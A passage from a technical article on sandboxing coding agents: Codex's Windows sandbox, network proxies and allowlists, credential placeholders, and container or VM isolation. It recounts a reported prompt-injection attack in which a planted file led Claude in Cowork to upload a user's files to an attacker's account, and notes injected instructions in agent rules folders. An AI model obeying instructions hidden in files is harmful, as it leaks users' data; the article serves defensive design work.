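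OpenAI wanted Codex to work in Windows itself. Wiesen began with three features that Windows already had and rejected all of them.

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, provides a real boundary, but it is made for apps whose developers know in advance exactly what the app will access. Wiesen found it too narrow for Codex, which runs shells, git, Python, build tools and any other programs the agent chooses.

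Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It can run almost any software and isolates it well. But the developer's checkout and tools are outside it, so Codex would have had to set up a second environment and connect the two. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Mandatory Integrity Control gives processes and files a trust level, such as low, medium or high. A low-trust process can't write to a medium-trust file, even if the file's ordinary permissions would allow it. Codex could have run its commands at the low level and marked the workspace as low, without needing an administrator. But every low-trust process on the machine, not just Codex's commands, would then have been able to write to the developer's source code.

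#### Checking every write twice

Wiesen's own design relies on Windows file permissions. Windows gives each user, group and login session a security identifier (SID), and every file and folder has an access control list of the SIDs that may read, change or run it. A SID doesn't have to belong to a real person, so Codex creates an artificial one called sandbox-write and lets it write to the workspace and any other folders the developer has chosen.

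Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and rights, and this type makes Windows check every write twice. The user account running the command must have permission to write, and so must at least one SID on a list in the token. The list contains sandbox-write, the current login session and the group Everyone.

| Attempted write | Does the developer's account have permission? | Does the token's list give permission? | Result |
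|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in the workspace | Yes | Yes, through sandbox-write | Succeeds |
| A tax return in the Documents folder | Yes | No | Fails |
| A Windows system file | No | No | Fails |
| A git hook in the workspace | Yes | No, Codex denies it explicitly | Fails |

Because the list includes Everyone, commands can still write to any folder where Windows lets all users write. Otherwise the rule is precise, and it doesn't affect the developer's own programs because only Codex's commands run with the restricted token.

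#### A network block that programs could ignore

The first version of the sandbox had to work without administrator rights, so that developers wouldn't face a Windows permission request just to use it. This ruled out the Windows firewall, so Wiesen instead changed the settings that commands inherit. The new settings sent web traffic to a proxy address where nothing was listening, made git's remote connections fail at once, and made commands that called ssh or scp, two standard programs for remote access, find dummy versions first.

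Wiesen called this block advisory because programs with their own networking code could ignore it. Wiesen therefore accepted the need for administrator rights.

Even with administrator rights, the first design couldn't use the Windows firewall, because a firewall rule can apply to a user or a program but not to an extra SID in a restricted token. A rule for the Codex program wouldn't have covered the git or Python processes it starts. A rule for Python would have cut off the developer's own Python scripts, and a rule for the developer's account would have cut off everything, including the web browser.

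Codex now solves this by running commands as one of two local Windows users it creates, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from the offline user and does not restrict the online user. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, but the token now belongs to one of these two users, so a firewall rule can apply to the agent's commands alone.

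#### What the redesign cost

The new users solved the network problem but created several others. Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's personal folder, so the sandbox users couldn't read much of what the developer could. Codex had to grant them read access to the developer's personal folder and to the main folders for Windows and its programs.

Starting a command also became more complicated. Codex runs as the developer, and Windows didn't reliably let it start a restricted process as another user. OpenAI therefore added a small program, the command runner, which Codex starts as the sandbox user. The runner then creates the restricted token and starts the command. Another new program handles the setup, so Codex itself never needs administrator rights.

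An administrator has to approve that setup, which is an obstacle on company laptops. OpenAI recommended the new version in its documentation from May 2026 but kept the old one for machines where company policy blocks the setup, so employees on the most tightly managed machines may get the weaker network protection.

Setup also takes time. Changing the permissions on a workspace can be slow, depending on how its folders are arranged. Granting read access to the system folders can be slow too, so Codex does it in the background to avoid making developers wait. Wiesen gives no timings but notes that the delay can recur whenever the rules change. On a Mac, Codex just writes a new profile, but on Windows it may have to change the permissions of real files and folders again.

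### What Microsoft's execution containers change

Codex needed these mechanisms because Windows had no sandbox suited to agents. Holmwood (2026) wrote in June that every coding-agent company had its own solution, but no operating-system company had provided one. Microsoft had just released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a sandbox for this purpose, and made it generally available in October 2026.

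Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes MXC as a layer above the various ways of isolating a program. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and MXC chooses a suitable container and enforces the list, which the agent can't edit. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent updating a website can change the site's code and read the production server's configuration but can't change that configuration, even if doing so looks like the quickest way to finish.

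A Codex code change listed by Navigara already lets users select MXC as the Windows sandbox. Codex then treats the sandbox as ready and skips the older setup prompts. The same change labels both of Wiesen's versions "legacy". MXC could remove the redesign's biggest drawback for developers who can't get an administrator's approval.

MXC still has gaps for companies. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that administrators would "soon" be able to manage MXC's containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling company devices. The Codex setting that limits which sandboxes employees may use covers only the two older versions, not MXC. A team also still needs the same inventory as before to decide what goes on the list.

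### Why some project files stay read-only

An agent shouldn't be able to change every file in its workspace. Git hooks, for example, are scripts in the project's .git folder that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as during a commit. If an agent could change a hook, the agent's code would run with all the developer's rights the next time the developer committed from an ordinary terminal.

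Editor settings can start programs too, and agent settings may control the sandbox itself. An agent that could edit .cursorignore could remove .env from the list of hidden files. Sandbox developers therefore make such files read-only, even inside a writable folder.

The tools differ in how much of the .git folder they protect. Codex protects all of it. The rules that Betts and colleagues publish from Cursor's Mac profile protect only git's hooks and configuration file, and those rules alone wouldn't prevent a commit. Zed blocks writes to .git by default and doesn't let the agent ask for an exception. That restriction is sensible, because a developer who granted an exception wouldn't know what the agent would write to the folder.

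Cursor's profile also protects .vscode, workspace files and most of the .cursor folder. It leaves a few subfolders writable, including those for agent rules and skills, so developers can ask the agent to write down a project's conventions there. However, a prompt injection could also make the agent leave instructions there for later sessions. Codex keeps its agent folders read-only, which is safer, but someone has to make those edits by hand.

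No list of protected files can completely prevent the agent's code from running outside the sandbox, because the agent often has to edit build scripts and tests that the developer also runs. If the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs with full access. Developers can reduce this risk by running builds inside the sandbox or by reading changes to build scripts before running them.

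Zed describes a different problem, in which an attacker replaces a folder the user has just approved with a link to another folder before the sandbox starts. The approval would then apply to the wrong folder. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and refuses to run the command. The attacker would have only a few hundred microseconds to make the switch but could try repeatedly, so Zed was right not to dismiss the attack as impractical.

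### How much the agent should be able to read

Sandboxes are usually much stricter about writing than about reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the whole computer by default, except for certain blocked folders. Codex is similarly open. When its new Windows users had much narrower read access, OpenAI treated this as a fault and fixed it.

With broad read access, almost everything works in the sandbox on the first day, and nobody has to list the files that commands need. A single test run may read the language's standard library, certificates for secure connections, a shared package cache and settings files in the developer's home folder. If the sandbox blocks one of these, the error message may not mention the sandbox.

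But only the network limit then protects SSH keys, cloud logins and other clients' source code, so one overly broad network exception could expose everything the agent can read.

A good compromise is to block reads in the home folder, which contains most of the secrets, and allow them on the rest of the disk. System folders contain most of the shared tools and few personal secrets. Claude Code's settings can block reads in the home folder but make an exception for the current project. Developers who keep their language tools or package caches in the home folder will have to allow those too, and can use the inventory to identify them.

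Claude Code merges the lists from the company, the project and the user, and permission to read a folder overrides a block on the folder that contains it. If a company blocks the home folder, a user can therefore reopen part of it, unless the administrator also turns on a setting that makes Claude Code ignore users' additions.

File rules don't protect secrets in environment variables, because a command inherits those without opening any file. Before running a command, Gemini CLI removes variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY, and variables whose values look like GitHub tokens. This catches the usual cases but could easily miss a password in a variable called DATABASE_URL.

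### Which harnesses have a sandbox

*Harness Engineering* compares the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. Only three of them, Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, have a full operating-system sandbox of their own. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI, while Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on.

| Harness | How it confines commands |
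|---|---|
| Codex | Operating-system sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows, on by default |
| Gemini CLI | Operating-system sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows, with containers as another option on Linux |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on macOS and Linux, off by default |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote workspaces |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional containers or bubblewrap |
| Hermes | No sandbox for local commands; can run them in a container or on another machine |
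| Pi | None built in; extensions can add one |
| OpenCode | None; permission rules only |
| Mistral Vibe | None; permission rules only |
| Aider | None |
| OpenClaw | None |

This is partly because a sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code. But Hermes and OpenCode are both very large programs, and their developers chose to put their effort elsewhere. Hermes, for example, scans files for prompt injections and blocks a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned approvals off. Newcomers also have less work to do now, because Anthropic publishes the code behind Claude Code's sandbox for others to use. One of Pi's optional extensions already uses it.

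Pi's developers left out a sandbox because, they argue in their documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Codex's first network block on Windows, which programs could ignore, supports this worry. But Pi's built-in tools run with all of the user's rights, and even a sandbox with known gaps can stop a mistaken command from deleting another project. Wiesen said plainly that the Windows block was weak and then replaced it, which seems better than having no block.

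## Network access and credentials

The default file limits in Codex and Claude Code seldom interrupt an agent because they allow what most coding tasks need. The default network limits are much stricter. Codex runs commands without network access by default, and Anthropic says Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, so the first command that needs the network fails or triggers a prompt.

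Many commands need network access. Installing a library requires a package registry, and fetching or pushing code requires the site that hosts it. Tests may call the company's internal services, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar error may want to read the documentation. Some traffic can't be switched off. According to *Internet Access*, the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, even the lowest level of network access lets the agent clone repositories and open pull requests (proposed changes), because the sandbox can't function otherwise.

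Documentation is the easiest of these to supply safely. By default, Codex searches an OpenAI-maintained index of web pages instead of fetching live pages, so the agent can look things up while its commands stay offline. The indexed text may still contain a prompt injection.

### How a request leaves the sandbox

A proxy is a program that network traffic must pass through, and it can inspect, refuse or alter that traffic. Suppose an agent working on the room-booking service runs npm inside Claude Code's sandbox to install a calendar library from the public registry.

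The operating system blocks all network access from the sandbox except through a proxy, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac. The proxy runs on the developer's machine but outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't change its rules.

Claude Code puts the proxy's address in environment variables, which npm, curl and git all read. A program that ignores these variables gets no connection at all, whereas under Codex's first network block on Windows it could still connect.

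When npm tries to connect to registry.npmjs.org, the proxy checks the hostname against the egress allowlist, the list of outside destinations that sandboxed commands may contact. If the hostname is on the list, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses the connection if the address belongs to the developer's own machine or to the service that gives cloud servers their credentials. Without the address check, whoever controls an allowed domain could point it at a private service.

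If the registry isn't on the list, Claude Code normally asks the developer, who can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the agent instead lists the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews them, and the proxy allows access to them only while that command runs. An administrator can turn off both options, so that the proxy refuses every unlisted host. GitHub's cloud agent often has nobody to ask, so it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

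Other tools vary this design. Eclipse Enclave's *Full agent autonomy, safely contained* describes an open-source sandbox that runs the proxy in a separate container next to the agent's. The sandbox also filters DNS lookups, which find a server's address but can themselves carry data to an outside server. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell allows a connection only if both the calling program and the destination match a rule, so a team can let git reach the code host without letting a test script do the same. This check is probably less precise for npm, because npm and most JavaScript tests both run on Node.js.

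According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on network access in local Codex gives commands an unrestricted direct connection unless the developer also turns on the proxy, which is off by default. Someone who turns on the network to install one library could easily give commands access to the whole internet by mistake.

### Tools that don't use the proxy

Plain ssh and most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to allowed hosts. Other tools fail less predictably. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests couldn't reach an outside service, and another user explained that Node.js fetch requests have to use the proxy variable.

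These failures look like network outages and produce messages such as "Network is unreachable". If the proxy itself refuses a host, the developer normally sees a prompt or the program receives an HTTP 403 error. Adding a host to the allowlist helps only if the proxy refused it.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox that avoids much of this problem. It sends all outgoing TCP connections, the type that web browsers, ssh and databases normally use, through a proxy on the host. If a program ignores the proxy settings, a second proxy intercepts its traffic and applies the same network policy. But only the first proxy can add credentials for AI services, so a program that ignores the settings may connect and then fail to log in.

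On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own localhost, the address a computer uses for itself, so the room-booking tests can't connect to a PostgreSQL database running outside the sandbox on the developer's machine. The safest fix is a test script that starts a temporary database in the same command as the tests, since a command can reach servers it starts. On a Mac, a setting lets commands reach the developer's localhost, but it opens every service there, including any that don't require a password.

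### Filtering by domain or by request

The simplest rule allows access to a whole domain. The proxy needs only the hostname, which it can read without decrypting the traffic, so most tools that use the proxy work normally.

A finer rule also covers each request's method (the kind of action, such as GET to fetch something or POST to send something) and path (the part of the address after the hostname). In GitHub's example, a rule for packages.contoso.corp allows access to every project on a company's package server, while a rule for packages.contoso.corp/project-1/ allows access to only one. Docker's *Policy concepts* describes rules that let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The proxy checks each request separately because one connection can carry many requests.

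HTTPS encrypts the method and path, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read them. It does this by posing as the website to the program and as the program to the website. The program would normally reject the proxy's certificate because it doesn't come from an authority the program trusts, so the team has to set up its own certificate authority and make the programs in the sandbox trust it.

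This is tedious because programs don't all use the same list of trusted authorities. Claude Code reads the operating system's list, but Anthropic says copies installed through npm need Node.js 22.15 or later to do so. Java keeps a separate list, and VirtusLab had to import the certificates into it by hand. Tools written in Go, such as GitHub's command-line program, may reject secure connections in Claude Code's Mac sandbox even when traffic isn't inspected. Anthropic's usual remedy is to run them outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. If a program accepts only one particular certificate, importing another won't help.

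Docker's proxy blocks a connection it can't inspect if the decision to allow it depends on the request's method and path. That is the right choice for security, but a tool that worked under a domain rule may stop working under a finer one. Inspection also exposes every password and document in the traffic to the proxy, which makes a flaw in the proxy more serious. GitHub's *Network Permissions* recommends inspection only where a team needs this level of control, which seems sensible. Some products, such as Docker's cloud sandboxes, filter only by destination.

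OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a coarser option in Codex's cloud service, which lets a developer limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for reading. This stops ordinary uploads, but an agent could still put a short secret in the URL of a GET request. The limit also interferes with git, which uses POST even to download code over HTTPS.

### An allowlist grants functions

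Anthropic thought of its allowlist roughly as a list of safe places until someone outside the company reported a problem in Cowork, its agent for general office work.

Cowork ran commands in a virtual machine that needed access to Anthropic's API for the product to work. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to that account through the API, without anyone breaking out of the virtual machine. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on its list of permitted destinations.

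Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available at the listed domain. It had allowed one domain so that Cowork could reach the model, but that entry also let Cowork send files to any customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though it goes to the same domain. The proxy also blocks headers (labelled fields at the start of a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't have put the token check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program using the API. However, a proxy inside the virtual machine is closer to the agent than one on the host, so it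 needs protection from the agent's commands.

Ready-made allowlists deserve the same suspicion. Claude Code's cloud sessions default to a network level called Trusted. Its allowed domains, listed in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, include package registries, every subdomain of amazonaws.com, and storage.googleapis.com. Amazon and Google run the last two, but anyone can open an account and store files there. Anthropic warns elsewhere that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can also let data out.

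For each domain, a team should ask whether the agent could send the company's data to a stranger's account there. If so, the team can allow only certain paths, require the company's own token, or leave the domain off the allowlist.

The hostname can also be misleading, because large hosting networks serve many websites from the same machines. Vercel points out that a request may reach a different site from the one named when the connection opened. The proxy has to inspect the encrypted traffic to catch this.

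Some traffic bypasses the allowlist. Claude Code's built-in web tools and local MCP servers run outside its sandbox, and GitHub's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connections to remote MCP services go through Anthropic's servers. An agent limited to one package registry may still be able to post in the company's chat through an MCP server.

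### Using a credential without holding it

Cowork's session token also protects the user's own credentials, which stay in the host computer's keychain (the operating system's protected store for passwords) and never enter the virtual machine. The agent instead uses the session token, which has narrower rights and can be revoked by Anthropic separately from the user's login. In *Agents need real sandboxes*, Šelajev (2026) uses the phrase "capability, not custody" for this approach, in which an agent can act for the user without holding the user's credentials.

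The same approach works for other companies' services. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a system in which the developer saves a key in the keychain. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally contain the key holds a placeholder. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in requests to domains approved for that key. Someone who steals the placeholder can't use it from another computer.

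For the services Docker supports directly, the proxy overwrites the header that contains the login. This should also stop an attacker's key in that header from working, as Cowork's fix does.

However, even when the real key is hidden, the agent can still do anything that key permits at the approved domain. Docker suggests supplying the GitHub token that the developer already uses on the host, which often permits far more than one task requires. The team should instead create a separate token with limited permissions and an early expiry date, so that a mistake in the proxy's rules does less damage.

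Claude Code has a similar feature called masking, in which each masked credential can have its own list of hosts. Developers should always fill in this list, because without it the proxy will send the real value to any host on the general allowlist, and those hosts could belong to dozens of companies.

Codex's cloud service takes a simpler approach to secrets. It makes them available during setup, when it installs the project's libraries, and removes them before the agent starts. The agent can't misuse them, but it also can't run tests that require a login.

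### Where placeholders break tools

Substitution works best when a program copies a key unchanged into a header of an HTTPS request. Programs that use credentials in other ways tend to fail:

- Docker's proxy doesn't insert credentials into unencrypted HTTP requests. For custom secrets, it replaces placeholders only in the chosen headers, not in the body of a request.
- Some programs check the format of a key when they start and reject the placeholder. Docker lets developers choose a placeholder with the right format.
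- Amazon's cloud tools never send their secret key. They use it to compute a signature over the request, so Claude Code's proxy has to sign the request again. It can't do so for streaming uploads or for links that a program has signed in advance.
- On a Mac, Claude Code can't mask a credential stored in a file, so it blocks the file, and any tool that logs in with that file stops working.
- If a service repeats a custom secret in its reply, Docker's proxy masks it there too, which can make the reply unreadable. The proxy also returns an error for partial downloads when the request contained a custom secret.

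A script can also break if it reads GITHUB_TOKEN and passes it to a program that doesn't use the proxy. The program receives the placeholder, so the login fails. Most of these failures are safe because the real key never leaves the host, but a developer may waste an hour checking a valid token.

This method mostly doesn't work for database passwords because database drivers don't send web requests. The room-booking team doesn't need it, because its test database contains only made-up data.

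### Git without the developer's key

Many developers connect to git over SSH, using a private key on their machine. An SSH agent is a program that holds the key and signs with it on request. Docker's sandboxes can forward signing requests to the host, so the private key stays there and git works normally. But any process in the sandbox can request a signature, including a malicious test script, and the SSH agent has no information about what the signature is for. The network policy still limits where the script can connect.

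Claude Code's local sandbox passes git's SSH connections through its proxy. This works on Linux once the developer has allowed the host, but it fails on a Mac, where Anthropic advises switching the repository to HTTPS.

For cloud sessions, Anthropic built a git proxy. Git in the session logs in to the proxy with a limited-scope credential. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch, then attaches the developer's real GitHub token and forwards the request. An agent can clone and fetch normally but can push only to the session's current working branch, a limit that a domain rule for github.com couldn't enforce. A prompt injection could still make the agent push bad code, but only to a branch that a colleague can review before merging.

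The restriction blocks some legitimate work. For example, an agent can't update a second branch, and a setup script gets an error if it tries to download a release from a repository that isn't attached to the session. The developer can update the second branch by hand, and can attach the other repository if the project needs it.

### Four ways to install a package

The room-booking agent's calendar library raises all of these problems at once. Package managers often run a new package's install script immediately. A network rule can't determine whether that script is malicious, but it can limit where the script sends any data it finds.

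With open network access, nearly every installation works on the first try, but a malicious script can send anything the agent can read to any server. Open access is reasonable only in a disposable environment without secrets or private code.

A registry allowlist removes most of those destinations. OpenAI's preset has 71 domains and saves developers some of the "trial and error" of finding the right ones, but it includes registries that a JavaScript project doesn't need, such as those for Ruby and Haskell. GitHub lets a team allow a single group, such as "node". Some packages still fail because their install scripts download a browser or a compiled program from another site. A package manager can also have trouble with the proxy, as Bun does in Claude Code's cloud sessions. And the public npm registry accepts uploads at the same domain as downloads, so an attacker could get the agent to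 publish private code as a package. A rule that allows only GET requests prevents this and still lets npm download libraries.

An internal mirror is a company server that keeps copies of public packages. If the agent installs packages from the mirror, the allowlist needs only one entry, and the company can hold back new versions for a few days, which is often long enough for someone to discover a malicious release. Docker can also fetch container images through such a mirror. Someone has to run the server, though, and a package it doesn't carry won't install.

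Harnesses also differ in how they treat internal addresses. Claude Code's proxy connects to an allowlisted hostname on the company's private network, but Codex's proxy blocks it until someone explicitly permits private addresses. If the mirror requires a login, a placeholder works well because npm sends its token in a header. Docker documents this for GitHub's package registry, using a token that can read packages.

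With a prefilled cache, a separate job downloads the libraries before the agent starts. Codex's cloud service does this in its setup phase, which has full internet access, and then runs the agent offline. Claude Code's cloud service runs a setup script, which should take less than about five minutes, then saves a copy of the disk and reuses it for about a week. Later sessions start with everything installed, so this is usually the fastest method.

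Caching packages doesn't make them safe. A malicious install script can do damage during setup, while the network is open and, in Codex, the secrets are still present. The team should therefore pin each library to an exact version and give the setup job only the credentials it needs.

| Method | Safety | Speed | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Data can go anywhere | Full download unless a local cache exists | Very little |
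| Registry allowlist | Data can still leave through uploads to allowed domains | Same as open access | Extra downloads from other sites; tools that ignore the proxy |
| Internal mirror | One destination, under the company's control | Often faster, because the server is nearby | Packages the mirror lacks; logins and private addresses without extra setup |
| Prefilled cache | The agent needs no network for packages; setup still does | Fastest after the first setup | New libraries and versions |

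The room-booking team already has a cache for everyday work, so its agent needs a mirror only for upgrades. A small team without a mirror could allow only GET requests to one public registry during upgrades. In both cases, the agent can work most of the day without asking anyone for network access.

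## Containers, virtual machines and remote development machines

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent in the developer's existing environment with fewer permissions. Containers, virtual machines and remote development machines instead move the work into a separate environment, which starts without the developer's files, tools or logins, so someone has to decide how much of the developer's setup to bring into it.

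A sandbox that starts empty is safer when people forget things. If nobody remembers an old folder of client data, a command in Claude Code's local sandbox can probably read it, but a command in a virtual machine can't. The drawback is that any tools people forget to add are missing too. The room-booking team would have to supply Python, Node.js, a browser, a database and the project itself before its agent could run all the tests.

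Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) asked 33 current and former users of agent sandboxes what problems they had run into. Most of the current users ran Docker's sandboxes or full virtual machines. Eight of the 33 had to set everything up from scratch, eight struggled with ports and networking, and seven found sharing files hard or slow. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. The sample was small and came partly from Prasakis's own professional network, so the exact ranking of complaints is unreliable, but the top three all concern getting the developer's setup to work inside the sandbox.

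### Which parts of the agent are inside

A running agent consists of several programs: the harness, shell commands, file-editing tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after each edit). A boundary can enclose all of these or only some.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, which Anthropic considers insufficient for fully unattended work. Anthropic tells developers who switch off approval prompts to run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, a separate tool that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire harness.

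An attacker can exploit a harness that runs outside the boundary. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, opening a stranger's project was enough to run the stranger's code. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads a project's settings. A sandbox around shell commands wouldn't have confined code that the harness started by itself, but a container or virtual machine around the whole agent would have.

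Hosted services usually put the harness, the workspace and every process the agent starts inside the sandbox. *Tide* (2026), a paper about memory use on such services, describes platforms that do this by giving each agent its own microVM. One physical machine serves many customers, so the providers want stronger isolation than a shared kernel provides.

When the harness and the commands share an environment, however, the agent can change the harness or the settings it depends on. Partly for this reason, *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) proposes separating the two. The agent stays on the developer's Mac and sends each command to a separate sandbox server on the same machine, which runs the command in a small Linux system. The command can reach only the folders and network hosts that the developer has allowed. Willison argues that this keeps the boundary well defined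 and easier to audit.

Willison released three such servers in November 2026. One uses Apple's containers and another uses QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. The third emulates a whole PC inside Node.js, so it needs no other software. All three use the same protocol, and Claude Code, Codex and a smaller harness called Pi can work with any of them. The emulated PC is the easiest to try, since it takes one command to start the sandbox and another to start Pi. But it has a 32-bit processor, so it can't run the 64-bit versions of tools that most developers use. Emulation is also much slower than running on the real processor.

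An external sandbox confines only what the harness sends to it. In Willison's demonstration, Pi starts with its built-in tools switched off, so file reads and edits go through the sandbox as well. Developers who connect another harness should check that its built-in tools are also off, because any left on still work directly on the Mac.

### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent out of the virtual machine

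Few of the office workers who use Cowork can judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on approval prompts and chose a virtual machine.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. The only parts of the user's computer inside it were the .claude settings folder and a folder the user had selected. In Claude Code, the harness determines for each command whether to apply the sandbox, so a clever prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside it. That version of Cowork had no program outside the virtual machine that could make such an exception.

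This design was very secure but unreliable. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now answer even when the virtual machine is down.

According to Anthropic, the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for the code the agent runs, but the harness is now outside the virtual machine, so a flaw in the harness, like the three in Claude Code, could affect the user's computer directly.

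Anthropic also moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when an update changed the software they depended on. Some could never have run inside it because they had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as a database. The virtual machine no longer limits these servers. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

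Cowork's design is now close to Willison's external sandbox, although Anthropic arrived at it by fixing failures. This is the best evidence that enclosing the whole agent causes real problems for users, at least on a personal computer. A hosted service has engineers who can repair a virtual machine that won't start, but an office worker usually has to wait for help.

#### Choosing what the agent may do to each folder

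Cowork can connect a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last option suits a folder of contracts that the agent should update but never delete. It doesn't replace a backup, because an agent that can edit a file can also ruin its contents.

Administrators can limit which folders employees may connect to Cowork. Cowork has to resolve links before it checks a folder against that limit, because a link inside a permitted folder could otherwise give the agent access to files elsewhere.

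#### Security software that can't look inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic showed Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't monitor the agent. The agent runs in a virtual machine, which appears to the EDR as a single program, and the EDR can't examine the processes inside it.

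Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. It acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring, and an attack could easily be over before anyone reads the log. A company that builds its own container images or remote machines can install monitoring software in them. Network traffic is the easiest thing to monitor on a laptop. Of the five microVM sandboxes that Prasakis tested, only Docker's listed the websites that programs inside it had tried to reach.

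### Docker's sandboxes on a laptop and in the cloud

Docker puts the whole agent in a microVM, where it can install packages and act as administrator without affecting the host. Docker offers three ways to give the agent the project.

With a direct mount, the usual choice, the agent edits the developer's real files and the changes appear immediately. The sandbox still protects the rest of the computer well, but the agent can change anything in the project, even the git hooks and agent settings that Codex's lighter sandbox keeps read-only. Docker tells developers to review the agent's changes as they would a stranger's pull request and to check git hooks separately, because the usual diff doesn't show them.

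In clone mode, the agent gets a read-only view of the repository and works on its own copy inside the microVM. It can commit there freely, which Codex's agent can't do, and the developer then fetches the commits with git. Several agents can work on the same project without interfering with one another. But the read-only view includes files that git ignores, so the agent can still read passwords in a .env file.

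A developer can also start a sandbox without connecting any folder. That is the safest choice for trying out unfamiliar code.

Docker's cloud version uses the same commands with an extra option, but the microVM runs on Docker's servers, which saves the laptop's memory and battery. According to Docker, a cloud sandbox can't use folders on the developer's computer, so the developer has to copy the files or clone the repository from its online host. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* says that a sandbox expires after one hour by default. The service then stops it if it can be resumed and deletes it if not, so anyone planning a long task should change the limit first.

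Moving a Docker sandbox from a laptop to the cloud copies its disk but not its running programs, its network rules or the contents of a directly mounted project. Docker also does not copy the credentials it manages, but it does copy any login that a program has saved in an ordinary file inside the sandbox. A developer should therefore delete those files before the move and check the network rules afterwards.

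### Stripe's prewarmed machines

The payments company Stripe had solved most of these problems before coding agents existed. Stripe's *Minions* describes the company's devboxes, cloud servers that hold its source code and run the services under development. Engineers connect their editors to a devbox over SSH, and many use a separate devbox for each task.

Stripe keeps a pool of devboxes ready, so an engineer can get a new one within about ten seconds. Each one already has the very large repositories cloned, the build and type-checking caches filled and the code-generation services running, so the engineer can run a test or start a web service immediately.

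Stripe's own coding agents, called minions, use the same devboxes. The machines have no real user data, no access to production services and no unrestricted internet connection. A mistake can therefore damage only one replaceable machine, so Stripe lets minions run any command without approval prompts. In February 2026, minions were producing more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, all reviewed by people.

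Minions can also use a small selection of the nearly 500 tools on Stripe's internal MCP server. These tools connect to systems outside the devbox, and Stripe has separate security controls to keep agents from doing anything destructive with them.

Stripe is a strong example of isolation with little friction, but most companies would find it expensive to copy, because its minions rely on years of work on tools for human engineers. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) reports how long it took the company, which makes the coding agent Devin, to build its own system: over a year for the microVMs and more than nine months for the software that manages thousands of them. Cognition sells a ready-made alternative, so it has a reason to emphasise the difficulty. Still, a company that already has good remote machines for its engineers should try those first.

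#### Tasks that wait for people

An agent may open a pull request in an afternoon and get a reviewer's comments two days later. Keeping its machine running until then is wasteful, but the agent needs its earlier work to respond to the comments.

Cognition saves a virtual machine's memory, running processes and files, shuts the machine down and later resumes it exactly where it stopped. It argues that containers can't do this reliably, which is one of its reasons for using virtual machines.

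Saving less than a full copy of memory is often enough. According to *Building an Internal Platform for AI Agents*, the finance company Ramp saves the sandbox's files and keeps the conversation and task status in a separate system, so the session survives if the machine is lost. In *The box an agent runs in*, Adwankar observed from inside a Claude Code cloud session that the processes end when the service reclaims an idle machine, but the disk survives. The agent can restart its test database in a few seconds. A full copy is worth saving mainly when a task depends on a program that takes a long time to reach its current state.

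### What developers notice, and what helps

#### Startup time

Adwankar measured about 0.4 seconds for a Claude Code cloud machine to boot and about 6.4 seconds until the harness was running, so a virtual machine that booted faster would hardly have shortened the delay.

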